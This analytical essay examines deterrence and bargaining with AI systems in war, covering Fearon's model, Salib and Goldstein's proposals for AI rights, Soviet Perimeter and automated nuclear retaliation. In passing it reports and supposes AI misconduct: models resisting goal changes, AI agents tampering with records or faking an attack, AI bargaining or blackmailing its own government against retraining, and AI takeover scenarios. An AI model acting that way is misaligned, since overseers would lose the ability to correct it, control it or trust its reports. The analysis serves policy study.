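The model may also doubt that the ultimatum is real. Developers test models with invented crises, so a system has some reason to suspect that any crisis is an exercise. Suppose that it weighs the damage just as the leader does, but would receive its gain of 20 as a score even in an exercise. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the crisis is invented, its expected loss falls from 50 to 15, which is less than the gain, so it attacks. This is plausible, given that AISI could not establish when the agents in its cyber-security exercise had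 understood that they were acting in the real world.

The rival also needs a way to communicate with the system. Most states would sensibly try to close any direct channel, because a rival that can send threats to the system can also send it false information or hidden instructions. The system would then learn of a threat only through its operators or intelligence reports, if at all.

Deterrence requires that the attacker be able to refrain. A missile in flight cannot, and neither can a program that fires on a fixed signal. An AI system may fail this condition even under a sensible government. A rival's threat may frighten the president into wanting to call off an attack, but the system may act before her order arrives, or her staff may not know how to halt every copy. Deterrence normally relies on a chain of command that links the person who fears the punishment to whoever can stop the attack.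 An AI system that its principals cannot stop breaks that link, however much they fear the consequences.

### When obedience earns nothing

A developer that threatens to shut down its own system must also assure the system that it will be spared if it behaves well. Salib and Goldstein argue that the developer's incentives undermine this assurance. For example, a system whose goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, so the developer will want to switch even if the first system has behaved well. A system that foresees this already expects the worst that the developer can do to it, so the threat gives it no added reason to behave. The economist George Stigler made a similar point about capital punishment, noting that once an offender faces execution, the law has no heavier penalty to deter further crimes.

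Suppose continued operation is worth 100 to a system, and disobedience would gain it 20 but lead to certain shutdown. If an obedient system has a 50 per cent chance of staying in service, obedience is worth 50 and the system obeys. If that chance is 10 per cent, obedience is worth only 10 and the system disobeys, even though the threat is just as severe and certain.

A developer could promise to keep obedient systems running, but the promise would be hard to believe. Companies routinely retire old models, and no military wants to fight with last year's system while its rival has a better one. The developer would have most reason to break the promise if it discovered that the system had its own goals. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments from around the end of 2024 in which models resisted attempts to change their goals. These experiments suggest that some models act as if they had something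 to protect, but they do not show that a threat would make a model behave better, since a model that expects retraining may conceal more.

### Why sides that could agree still fight

Threats of this kind fail because the system gets nothing in return for holding back, whereas a deal might offer it something. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon proposed a model of such deals to explain why states go to war even though war destroys things both sides want.

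Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 from the war whoever wins. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is at least as good for both as war. The range is 20 wide because war would destroy 20 in total. This model is attractive for thinking about AI because peace in it does not require goodwill or shared values.

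One reason for war is that the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at only 0.5. A expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so it demands at least 70. B expects 50 − 10 = 40, so it will concede at most 60. With these losses, no split satisfies both sides whenever A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than 0.2.

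The other reason is that one side cannot trust the other to keep a bargain. Suppose, with the original numbers, that everyone knows A's chance of victory will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and that only the final division counts. Once A is stronger, it can expect 80 from war, so it will leave B at most 20. B can expect 30 by fighting now, so it attacks. Both sides would have preferred a lasting 60–40 split, but A has no way to assure B that it will still accept 60 when it could demand 80. B attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, whereas governments in Ellsberg's model fear an imminent attack.

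If the interim division also counted, A might be able to appease B with a generous share at the start. Fearon argued in later work, which Goldstein cites, that bargaining can still prevent war when power shifts gradually. Sudden shifts are more dangerous because they leave less time for compensation.

### Goldstein's argument about AI and humanity

Goldstein applies this model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level abilities. He supposes that together they could gather enough power to challenge states, whether as a single agent, a swarm of copies or something like a government. Such systems are very different from a language model that proposes targets to an American commander. His argument is useful here because it separates the reasons humans and AI might fail to reach a deal that would benefit both.

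The parties might disagree about who would win. People measure AI with benchmarks, but nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of victory, and there is no earlier war to use as a guide. Some weapons, such as pathogens, would not harm the AI side. Researchers also know little about how a model will pursue a goal outside its training conditions. Two sides can share this uncertainty and still agree on the odds, so Goldstein adds reasons they might disagree: humans and AI may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, each may bluff, and many people may assume that software will always be docile. If humans put the AI's chance of winning at 0.1 and the AI puts it at 0.4, the gap would eliminate the bargaining range in the example. The AI could try to close the gap by demonstrating what it can do, but if it revealed a hidden way into human networks, humans could then repair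 the flaw.

Changes in power create a second obstacle. AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they increasingly help to build their successors. Humans would then be in B's position, with a reason to fight before the AI becomes stronger. An AI could also be in B's position if humans asked it to accept an off-switch. Suppose its chance of winning is 0.4 now and would be 0.05 with the switch in place, with the same prize and costs as before. Fighting now is worth 30 to it, but after it agrees, humans could expect 85 from war and would leave it at most 15. Such a bargain is hard to reach because it changes each side's chance of winning the next dispute. Fearon's example was the Golan Heights, where holding the high ground gives a military advantage.

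A third obstacle would affect how far a war escalates after it begins. Each side might prefer to keep the war limited but fear that the other will not. In Goldstein's illustration, both sides get 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it is more than 50 per cent confident that the other will. Schelling argued that enemies get this confidence from focal points, which are lines so conspicuous that each side expects the other to recognise them. Examples are a shoreline, a national border, and the difference between nuclear and conventional explosives.

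Focal points, the traditional lines that limit a war, usually work because both sides would lose something if the lines disappeared. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed aiming at enemy forces instead of cities, to give the enemy the strongest reason to spare American cities. An AI may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, and nuclear weapons may be no worse for it than other bombs. A language model has learned from human writing where these lines are, but it may have no reason to respect them if it undervalues the cities they protect.

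### His remedies

Several of Goldstein's proposals address the causes. Developers could measure military capabilities better, study how models work internally, run war games, and build systems that weigh evidence more as humans do. They could also cap how fast capabilities grow and limit the use of AI to improve AI. To create focal points, states could keep military and civilian systems clearly separate. They could also revive the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that states publish price lists for acts of war. The AI version would match each human city with a computing cluster. Goldstein also considers giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, and a place in democratic institutions.

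Some of these remedies conflict. He suggests building AI systems with many different designs so that they would find it harder to unite against humans, but this variety would also make them harder to measure and predict. A territory would give an AI something to lose, but also a base to fight from. A cap on improvement shifts power in the same way as an off-switch, so an AI strong enough to resist it might do so. The case for better measurement is much easier to accept, because measurement would help even if no AI ever bargains with anyone, and a defence ministry could begin with the systems it already owns.

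### Rights as something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose changing the legal position of AI systems to give them a reason to value peace. Their model has two players, humans and AI, and each can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by humans includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The table gives the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
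| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. The numbers are assumed, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, and other plausible payoffs would make peace easier. They chose this game partly because it is the hardest to escape.

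Salib and Goldstein reject a legal right not to be shut down as too fragile a remedy. For an AI to prefer obedience to attack when humans exploit its labour, the right has to leave it with a payoff of more than 1,000. Humans will exploit the AI within those limits only if they keep more than 3,000. The prize must therefore exceed 4,000, so the right could work with a prize of 5,000 but not if war is a little more destructive and the prize is 3,999. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would go on honouring a right that costs them money.

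They favour giving AIs the private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. If each such exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a successful attack.

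Rights would also make graded punishment possible. A court could fine an AI that owns property or bar it from certain kinds of business, so the AI would have something to lose besides its existence. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, including disclosure to regulators and a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. They would not give AI systems rights to privacy or to copy themselves freely.

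Their arithmetic omits the chance that the AI will not be around to trade. They say that discounting future gains would generally just require more exchanges, but this is true only when the discount is very small. Suppose the owner replaces the AI with probability *r* after each exchange. The expected value of trading is then 3/*r*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06 per cent. If replacement is more likely than that, no number of planned exchanges makes peace worth more than attack. Larger gains per exchange would raise this limit, but an AI that is short-lived or expects an upgrade next month remains a poor candidate for this kind of deterrence.

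Even with good prospects for trade, each side will attack if it expects the other to. Each side needs to be more than 50 per cent confident of the other's restraint if lasting trade is worth 6,000, but only about 17 per cent confident if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade can build such restraint among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But these people already had homes and families to protect, so the findings may not apply to AI systems.

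The proposal is poorly suited to military systems. Salib and Goldstein suggest duties for AI systems that include a ban on investing in weapons, but a state that puts an AI in command of weapons has already given it what the ban is meant to keep from it. Owning property would also make an AI easier for an enemy to influence, because an enemy that can threaten its assets can also offer it more.

### Where the bargaining model may not apply

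Bargaining protects the weaker side only if the stronger side would lose something by fighting. If an AI would win with probability 0.99 and lose nothing by fighting, it would accept no less than 99 of the 100 at stake in Fearon's example. Goldstein excludes such systems from his argument and compares them to humans who step on anthills. Salib and Goldstein also concede the point, but they think it would apply only to an extraordinarily powerful AI. An AI that was better than people at everything would still have limited computing time, and might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could do something more valuable. This reply assumes that people's work would be worth more to the AI than the resources needed to keep them alive, which might not be true if the AI were short of energy.

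AI systems might also be better than governments at keeping promises. An AI system could in principle let the other side inspect its code, or accept a change that made it unable to break an agreement, while a human leader cannot let others inspect her mind or bind her successors. In Fearon's example, A could then offer B a 60–40 split that it would still honour after growing stronger, and B would have no reason to attack. This is a serious objection to the claim that commitment problems must be worse with AI. For now, though, inspecting a large neural network does not reveal what it will do in a war, and the inspector would also have to know that the inspected copy was the one in command. Humans would have to keep their side of the bargain too, and an AI has no better way of binding a future government than anyone else.

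The assumption least likely to hold for present systems is that each side has stable goals and acts as one. Goldstein argues that his analysis covers many arrangements, from a single agent to a coalition, because the structure of the game matters more than who plays it. But a coalition must still keep the same goals long enough to make a deal and honor it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack showed no clear evidence of a goal that outlasted their task. Humans are also divided, so one government could reach an agreement with an AI that a rival government had strong reasons to wreck.

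If an AI system's goals change with each task or software update, nobody can make a lasting bargain with it, and a threat that deters one version may not deter the next. A state that wants to deter an attack by such a system has to threaten the people who deployed it. They can understand an ultimatum and have cities to lose, but the threat will work only if they can stop the system in time.

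## Handing retaliation to a machine to make a threat credible

A state can also have a machine carry out retaliation that its leaders might hesitate to order. This is attractive because leaders only have to carry out a nuclear threat after it has failed to deter.

Suppose an enemy strikes first and destroys a third of a country, including the cities its president wanted to protect. She still has missile submarines at sea, but if she fires, the enemy will launch the missiles it has kept in reserve. Suppose also that she values what she would then lose at 50 units and punishing the attacker at 5. Firing would leave her 45 units worse off than doing nothing, so if she thinks only about consequences, she won't fire. An attacker who can work this out beforehand has little reason to fear her. Grief or anger might make her fire anyway, so such threats keep some credibility.

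Schelling's answer was the commitment device, a way of giving up a later choice so that others will believe a threat or promise. He illustrated it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. This fails if the other driver does not see him do it or has also thrown out his own wheel.

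He also described a weaker method, the "threat that leaves something to chance". If two climbers share a rope, neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can step closer to the edge, where a slip would kill both. Governments do something similar when they put missiles on hair-trigger alert. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that such measures still leave the final choice to a person, and that an automated launch system could go further. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's statement that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal."

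### Choosing someone who would fire

A leader who cannot credibly threaten to retaliate can hand the decision to someone more willing to carry out the threat. Economists call this strategic delegation. A racketeer does this when he sends a known brute to collect his debts.

Suppose the president gives the submarines to a general who values punishing the attacker at 80. After an attack he would weigh 80 against the further loss of 50, and fire. If the president keeps control, the attack comes and she loses 100. If the general has control and the enemy knows it, the attack may never come, but if it does she loses 145: the original 100 plus a net 45 from his retaliation. She should delegate if this brings the chance of attack below 100/145, or about 69 per cent. She chooses the general because his aims differ from hers, whereas in the airfield example any difference between the system's aims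 and the commander's was a disadvantage.

If a leader delegates retaliation to a general, the enemy must believe that she cannot overrule him after an attack, since by then she would want to. Before an attack, however, she needs to be able to overrule him in case he is about to respond to a false alarm. The Soviet system Perimeter addressed this conflict by transferring launch authority only when the leadership could no longer use it.

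### How Perimeter worked

Accounts differ in detail, but in most of them the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet soil for the light, seismic shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If they registered an attack, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the leadership. The decision would stay in Moscow unless contact had been lost, in which case launch authority would pass to a small duty crew in a bunker.

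In an interview carried by Daily Kos (2009), a writer with a book on the system describes three or four officers in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow. They had a checklist to confirm that the switch was on, the lines to the commanders were cut, and there was evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three were true, they could launch command rockets, which would launch the larger missiles. In this version, a machine determines when the officers receive authority to launch, but they still decide whether to fire.

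The main dispute is about a version without the officers. For *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, John Hines interviewed Viktor Surikov, who had spent over 30 years building and testing missiles and related systems. Surikov said he and his subordinates had designed sensors to launch the command rockets automatically if the leadership was dead or out of contact. His institute's director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry approved the design. Marshal Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of General Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized". General Danilevich, another interviewee, said the Soviets had explored automatic systems but stopped because they considered them too dangerous and unreliable.

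Several other interviewees in the same study, however, said the automatic trigger was in place, to be activated only in a crisis, according to Burr and Savranskaya (2009) in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. In the 1990s Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, also claimed that Russia had inherited a doomsday machine. The Independent reported that other specialists thought this unlikely but not impossible. Surikov gave the most specific account, naming who approved the trigger and who refused it, and Danilevich's account is consistent with it. A crewed bunker therefore seems more likely than a fully automatic trigger, but the evidence consists of elderly men's memories of secret work, and Surikov's interview is known from Hines's notes.

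Perimeter was an odd commitment device because the Soviet Union did not announce it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which relays a *Wired* article, the system came online in 1985 and became an open secret only in 1993. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a line in the film *Dr. Strangelove* about the mistake of keeping such a machine secret.

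Secrecy makes more sense if the system was meant to influence leaders in Moscow. *Perimeter, again*, a blog post on the same *Wired* article, quotes a Russian source named Zheleznyakov, who said the system's purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire at the first warning. Soviet leaders did have reason to fire early. Surikov told Hines that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption, because knowledgeable leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could withstand an American attack and still respond effectively.

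### What the rival has to believe

A machine meant to deter a foreign rival has to change what the rival believes. Suppose the rival would gain 40 from an attack and lose 100 from any retaliation. If the rival puts the probability of retaliation at *p*, it expects a net gain of 40 − 100*p* from attacking, so it holds back once *p* exceeds 0.4. It thinks the president would probably not retaliate and puts *p* at 0.3, so it expects to gain 10 and attacks. If an automatic trigger raises *p* to 0.9, the rival expects to lose 50 and holds back.

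The rival does not have to be sure that the trigger exists. Suppose it thinks the defender's announcement is true with probability *t*, and that otherwise the president still decides. Then

*p* = 0.9*t* + 0.3(1 − *t*),

which exceeds 0.4 once *t* is more than one sixth. A state could therefore gain a good deal by bluffing, and its rivals know this.

A threat is harder to make credible when it depends on an AI system with its own goals. Suppose the rival accepts that the president has handed over the decision, but cannot verify what the AI wants. The rival sees a one-in-three chance that the system would do as the president announced and retaliate with probability 0.9, and a two-in-three chance that some other goal would make it hold back, retaliating with probability only 0.075. The overall probability of retaliation, *p*, is then 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, and the rival attacks.

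The rival would be deterred if it were about 39 per cent confident that the AI would do as announced, but a simple trigger would need only about 17 per cent confidence that it exists. The threshold is lower for the trigger because a rival that doubts it still has to worry that the president might retaliate, whereas the AI has replaced her. If the rival thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the AI would do as announced, *p* falls to 0.28, and the threat is less credible than before she delegated.

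The defender must also weigh any gain against the added risk of a false launch. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a crisis in which the rival would attack if the president kept control, and that the attack would do the defender 100 units of harm. A trigger that deterred every such attack would prevent 1 unit of harm a year on average. If a false launch would start a war that did the defender 500 units of harm, the trigger is worth having only if false launches happen less than once in 500 years. By the 3/*n* rule, the defender would need 1,500 years of operation without a false launch to be 95 per cent confident of that. Switching the system on only in a crisis would reduce the exposure, but a crisis is also when a broken cable is most likely to be mistaken for an attack. If the rival does not believe the machine would retaliate, the machine adds this risk without deterring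 the rival.

### Experiments on automated threats

No state is known to have used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

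In one version Putin keeps the decision to launch, and in the other he announces that AI systems will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions state that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and the automated version adds that the system is on. The first study also specified whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. That wording might have exaggerated the contrast, and the later two studies dropped it.

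| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Comparison | Different people read each version | Different people read each version | Each MP read both, in random order |
| Perceived chance that Russia would fire if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | 39.1 per cent with automation, 38.5 without (no significant difference) |
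| Willingness to cross the line | Lower with automation | Lower, but not significantly | 9 points lower with automation (*p* ≈ .02) |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | 28.2 per cent with automation, 26.3 without (no significant difference) |

In the first study, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. Automation did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia, or their support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a nuclear threat of either kind pushes these attitudes close to their limits.

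The MPs' answers are harder to explain because they became more willing to back down without thinking Russia was any more likely to fire. In theory, automation works by making a threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought that an unprecedented system would make retreat easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. Even in the first public study, perceived credibility accounted for only just over 25 per cent of the effect, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper.

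The earlier version also reports how MPs responded to a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat under human control reduced MPs' support for crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and an automated threat reduced it by 0.56. Making the nuclear threat explicit, which requires no machine, therefore accounted for about 70 per cent of the automated threat's effect.

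Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that fear of an accident could encourage a target to back down. This is doubtful, because their question was about a mistaken launch even if NATO did not cross the line. That danger gives NATO no reason to comply, since NATO would face it either way.

The experiments do not show whether a government could make others believe in such a system, because the scenario told respondents that it was on. The scenario also did not suggest that the AI might have aims of its own. The respondents faced no real danger, few MPs are nuclear experts, and the threat was meant to protect a conquest, not to deter a nuclear attack. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later summary for a general audience, calls the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest". That seems right for the public samples, but the MPs' unchanged estimates are a serious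 problem for the claim that automation adds credibility.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needs an equivalent of Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. They reasoned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to a first strike, so an attack might cripple American nuclear command before anyone could order retaliation. In a passage that Schwartz and Horowitz quote, they write that to maintain deterrence the country may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", which they admit "might seem unfathomable".

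Lowther and McGiffin are right that a retaliatory force needs a command that survives the attack, as Wohlstetter recognised. An attacker that hopes to prevent retaliation by killing the leadership would lose that hope if it believed a dead hand would retaliate anyway.

Critics object first to removing people from the decision. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams think AI can help in other parts of nuclear deterrence, but they write that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making", because accountable people should make the moral judgement.

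Others doubt that the system would work. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and this bias contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983. An enemy might also hack the retaliation system. In war games run by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

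Giving people a chance to override the machine may not help much. In one of the Patriot accidents of 2003, the air-defence crew had a minute to stop the system before it shot down a British aircraft, killing both people on board. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the crew chose to trust the system.

These objections apply most strongly to a system that launches on warning. A system that waits until it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the leadership is much harder to fool, and it can wait if the missiles are on submarines. But such a system hardly needs AI. Officers with advance authority could also retaliate after the leadership's death, and American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Schwartz and Horowitz would prefer that nuclear states strengthen their second-strike forces, which would reduce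 the temptation to automate. Horowitz similarly argues that the more confidence a state has in those forces, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI.

### When the machine can think again

A seismic sensor wired to a rocket commits its owner to retaliate because the sensor cannot reconsider. An AI system that can reason would consider, as a president would after an attack, what firing could still achieve. If its goal was to protect the country's people, it would see that retaliation could only kill more people, and it would hold fire, as the president would. A system that wanted to protect its own data centre might also hold fire. Handing over the decision would then leave the credibility problem unsolved, because the threat would depend on whether the machine would choose to fire.

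Schwartz and Horowitz write that computers do not care about the costs of nuclear use unless that concern is "integrated into their programming". Developers of commercial language models train them to refuse to help with mass killing. If a state built an automatic retaliation system from such a model, the model might refuse to launch.

Engineers could instead train the system to value retaliation for its own sake, but it might then fire early. Suppose it would score 100 for launching its whole force and 50 for launching the half that would survive an attack. In a crisis, it estimates the chance of attack at 0.3. Waiting has an expected score of 0.3 × 50 = 15, because the system scores nothing if there is no attack to retaliate against. Firing at once scores 100 minus the penalty for an unprovoked launch, so the system waits only if that penalty exceeds 85. Its designers would presumably set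 a much larger penalty, but the system might avoid it by recording an attack that never happened. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack showed an interest in tampering with records of their own actions.

An AI given control of retaliation could also bargain for itself. Delegating to it leaves the AI in control, unlike throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken, which leaves nobody in control. The AI could demand more computing power, or a promise that nobody will retrain it, in return for hiding from the enemy that it would not retaliate. If exposure would bring an attack that does 100 units of damage, the government should be willing to make concessions worth almost that much to keep the AI silent. The enemy could make the AI an offer too. No AI system is known to have tried this with a weapon, and an agent whose goals end with its current task would be poorly suited to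 blackmail.

A state that only wants its threat to retaliate to be credible should prefer a simple trigger. But a simple trigger could launch on a false alarm of the kind Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983, and the judgement that would let an AI dismiss a false alarm could also let it call off a real retaliation. Engineers could use a trained classifier to estimate whether nuclear weapons had exploded, and a fixed rule to launch above a set level of confidence. The classifier would not decide whether retaliation was worthwhile, but it could still make mistakes, and an enemy would know to target it with false signals.

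### Whether a rival could check

A state that relied on a reasoning system might try to show rivals what the system would do. Publishing the system's training objective would reveal what the developers rewarded, but not what the system learned. An objective detailed enough to be convincing might also show an enemy how to attack without triggering retaliation.

Schwartz and Horowitz think states are highly unlikely to share the source code of a launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A rival could easily understand the few rules of a simple trigger, but might then find a way to disable it. Letting a rival inspect a large neural network would carry the same risk, and inspection cannot yet show how the system would behave in a war.

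A state could also use signals that reveal less, such as staging a demonstration or having its leader announce the system publicly and risk embarrassment if the claim proved false. The rival's spies might confirm the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz think it would be more believable from an autocrat who distrusts his army or a government that is losing a war. This evidence could establish that a system exists and is switched on, but it would be much weaker evidence that an AI with its own goals would retaliate, because the AI might behave differently in a demonstration than in a war.

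A state might let its rival test a copy of the AI in thousands of simulated crises, although this would also let the rival practise defeating it. On the earlier figures, the rival would be deterred if it were only about 39 per cent confident that the AI would retaliate as announced, so imperfect tests might be enough. The same tests might not justify switching the AI on. The defender needs much stronger evidence for that, because one false launch in 500 years would cancel the benefit.

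## Convincing a rival that no attack is coming

A deterrent threat works only if the target also believes the assurance inside it, that the defender will spare it if it holds back.

Suppose a rival would gain 20 by attacking, and the defender's weapons could do it 100 units of damage. The rival sees a 0.5 chance of that damage if it attacks, so attacking is worth 20 − 50 = −30. If it holds back, it still sees some chance, *a*, that the weapons will hit it, so holding back is worth −100*a*. It prefers to hold back only while *a* is below 0.3. More generally, if *G* is the gain, *D* the damage and *p* the chance of suffering it after an attack, the rival holds back when

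(*p* − *a*) × *D* > *G*.

If *p* and *a* are equal, no amount of damage will deter the rival, because good behaviour earns it nothing.

A defender that hands its weapons to an AI might hope to raise the chance that it retaliates if attacked, *p*, from 0.5 to 0.7. But if the rival suspects that the AI could attack unprovoked, the chance it assigns to such an attack, *a*, might rise from 0.1 to 0.4. The threat then deters less, even though retaliation is more certain, because *p* − *a* shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3.

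### Promising restraint on an AI's behalf

Governments can make their restraint believable by choosing forces that are poorly suited to striking first. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that at several points in the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war. Leaders can also stake their reputations on a public promise. Patell and Guest cite Takei, who concluded from a 2025 survey experiment that the penalty for publicly breaking such a promise can make it credible.

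These methods work because the leader who makes the promise knows what she intends, controls what happens, and suffers consequences if she breaks her word. These conditions may not hold for an AI with its own goals. A president can sincerely promise not to attack even though neither she nor the rival can verify what the system would do. The rival's spies could read every cabinet paper, find no plan for war, and still not know whether the system would attack.

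A leader could try to remove a rival's doubt by making the system completely predictable, but her generals would object. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, argues that a perfectly predictable autonomous weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy one. He also expects militaries to keep replacing their systems to stay ahead, so a rival may learn little about the next generation from its experience with the last.

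### Two risks that are tolerable only separately

Suppose a government would lose 100 if it were struck first and 20 if it struck first. It does better to strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 0.2. If it sees a 0.15 chance that its rival's leaders will order an attack and an independent 0.10 chance that their AI will start one, the chance of an attack is 1 − (0.85 × 0.90) = 0.235. Waiting then has an expected loss of 23.5, so the government does better to strike, though it would have waited if it had faced only one of these risks.

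The leaders could compensate for their AI by reassuring the rival more about their own intentions. If they lowered the rival's estimate of the chance that they intend to attack from 0.15 to 0.11, the total would fall to about 0.2. But if the rival put the AI's chance of attacking above 0.2, even complete trust in the leaders would not bring the total down that far.

The AI's true rate may also be much lower than the rival thinks. If the engineers have good grounds to put it at 0.01, and the rival believes them, the total is about 0.16 and the rival waits. When the true rate is that low, the danger comes entirely from the engineers' inability to show the rival what they know.

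The result depends on two assumptions, that the risks are independent and that the AI could do as much damage as a full attack. If the AI would attack only when the leaders were about to order an attack anyway, it would add nothing to the 0.15. A tense crisis, however, could raise both estimates together. If the AI controlled only a few missiles, able to do damage worth 40, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.15 × 100 + 0.085 × 40 = 18.4, where 0.085 is the chance that the AI attacks when the leaders do not, and the rival would wait. Keeping most weapons out of the AI's reach is therefore a form of assurance, provided the rival can tell that they are out of reach. Satellite images can show how many missile launchers there are, but not what software controls them.

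### An order, an accident or the AI's own choice

Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat sinks a rival's coastguard vessel. The government operating the boat may have ordered the attack, or the boat may have malfunctioned. Leys describes a third possibility, in which the machine adopts a strategy of pre-emptive strikes that its commanders never foresaw. The attack would look the same to survivors in each case, but the rival should expect something different to happen next.

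| How the rival reads the sinking | What it should expect next | What could prevent another attack |
|---|---|---|
| An order | More attacks if the leaders still see a gain in them | Threats and promises that change the leaders' calculation |
| An accident | Probably nothing until the same fault recurs | Finding and repairing the fault |
| The AI's own choice | Another attack whenever its objective favours one | Leaders who are willing and able to stop the system |

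The boat's owners may not know the cause, but they know whether they gave an order. Kenneth Payne's simulation of nuclear crises includes this asymmetry. According to the forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, only the player who escalates by accident knows that it was an accident.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the government ordered the sinking. The government then announces that its AI did it. If an innocent government would say this 90 per cent of the time and a guilty one 60 per cent of the time, the announcement lowers the rival's estimate of guilt only to 50 per cent.

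The announcement could calm the crisis if the rival believed it. The rival's leaders would have less reason to expect a planned campaign, and could explain to their own public why they were not retaliating. But by making the announcement, the government also admits that it has an armed system it does not control. Suppose the rival's estimate of the chance of an ordered attack falls from 0.15 to 0.05, while its estimate of the chance of an attack by the AI rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The estimated chance of at least one attack then rises from 0.235 to 0.335, so a true announcement makes a pre-emptive strike more likely even though the rival fully believes it. If the government also shuts the system down and the rival can confirm this, the estimated chance of an attack falls to 0.05.

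### When the excuse is false

"Our AI did it" would be a very useful excuse for a government that wanted to sink a rival's vessel. If rivals always accepted the excuse, states could make small attacks and blame the software each time, but if they never accepted it, a real malfunction could start a war.

One solution is for the rival to accept the excuse but demand more in return than a government would gain from a deliberate sinking. Suppose the government gains 10 from a deliberate sinking and would lose 30 if the rival retaliated. If the rival accepts an apology and compensation worth 4, the government still gains 6 overall. If the rival demands compensation and other concessions worth 12, the government loses 2 overall, while a government that didn't order the sinking would still rather give up 12 than lose 30. This works even if the rival never learns whether the sinking was deliberate.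 It also gives governments a reason to control their systems better.

Having to pay compensation would not stop a government that planned a much larger attack. If sinking the vessel prepared the way for an invasion worth 200, the government would pay 12 to delay the rival's response. So compensation is weak evidence of peaceful intentions, even though it can deter small attacks.

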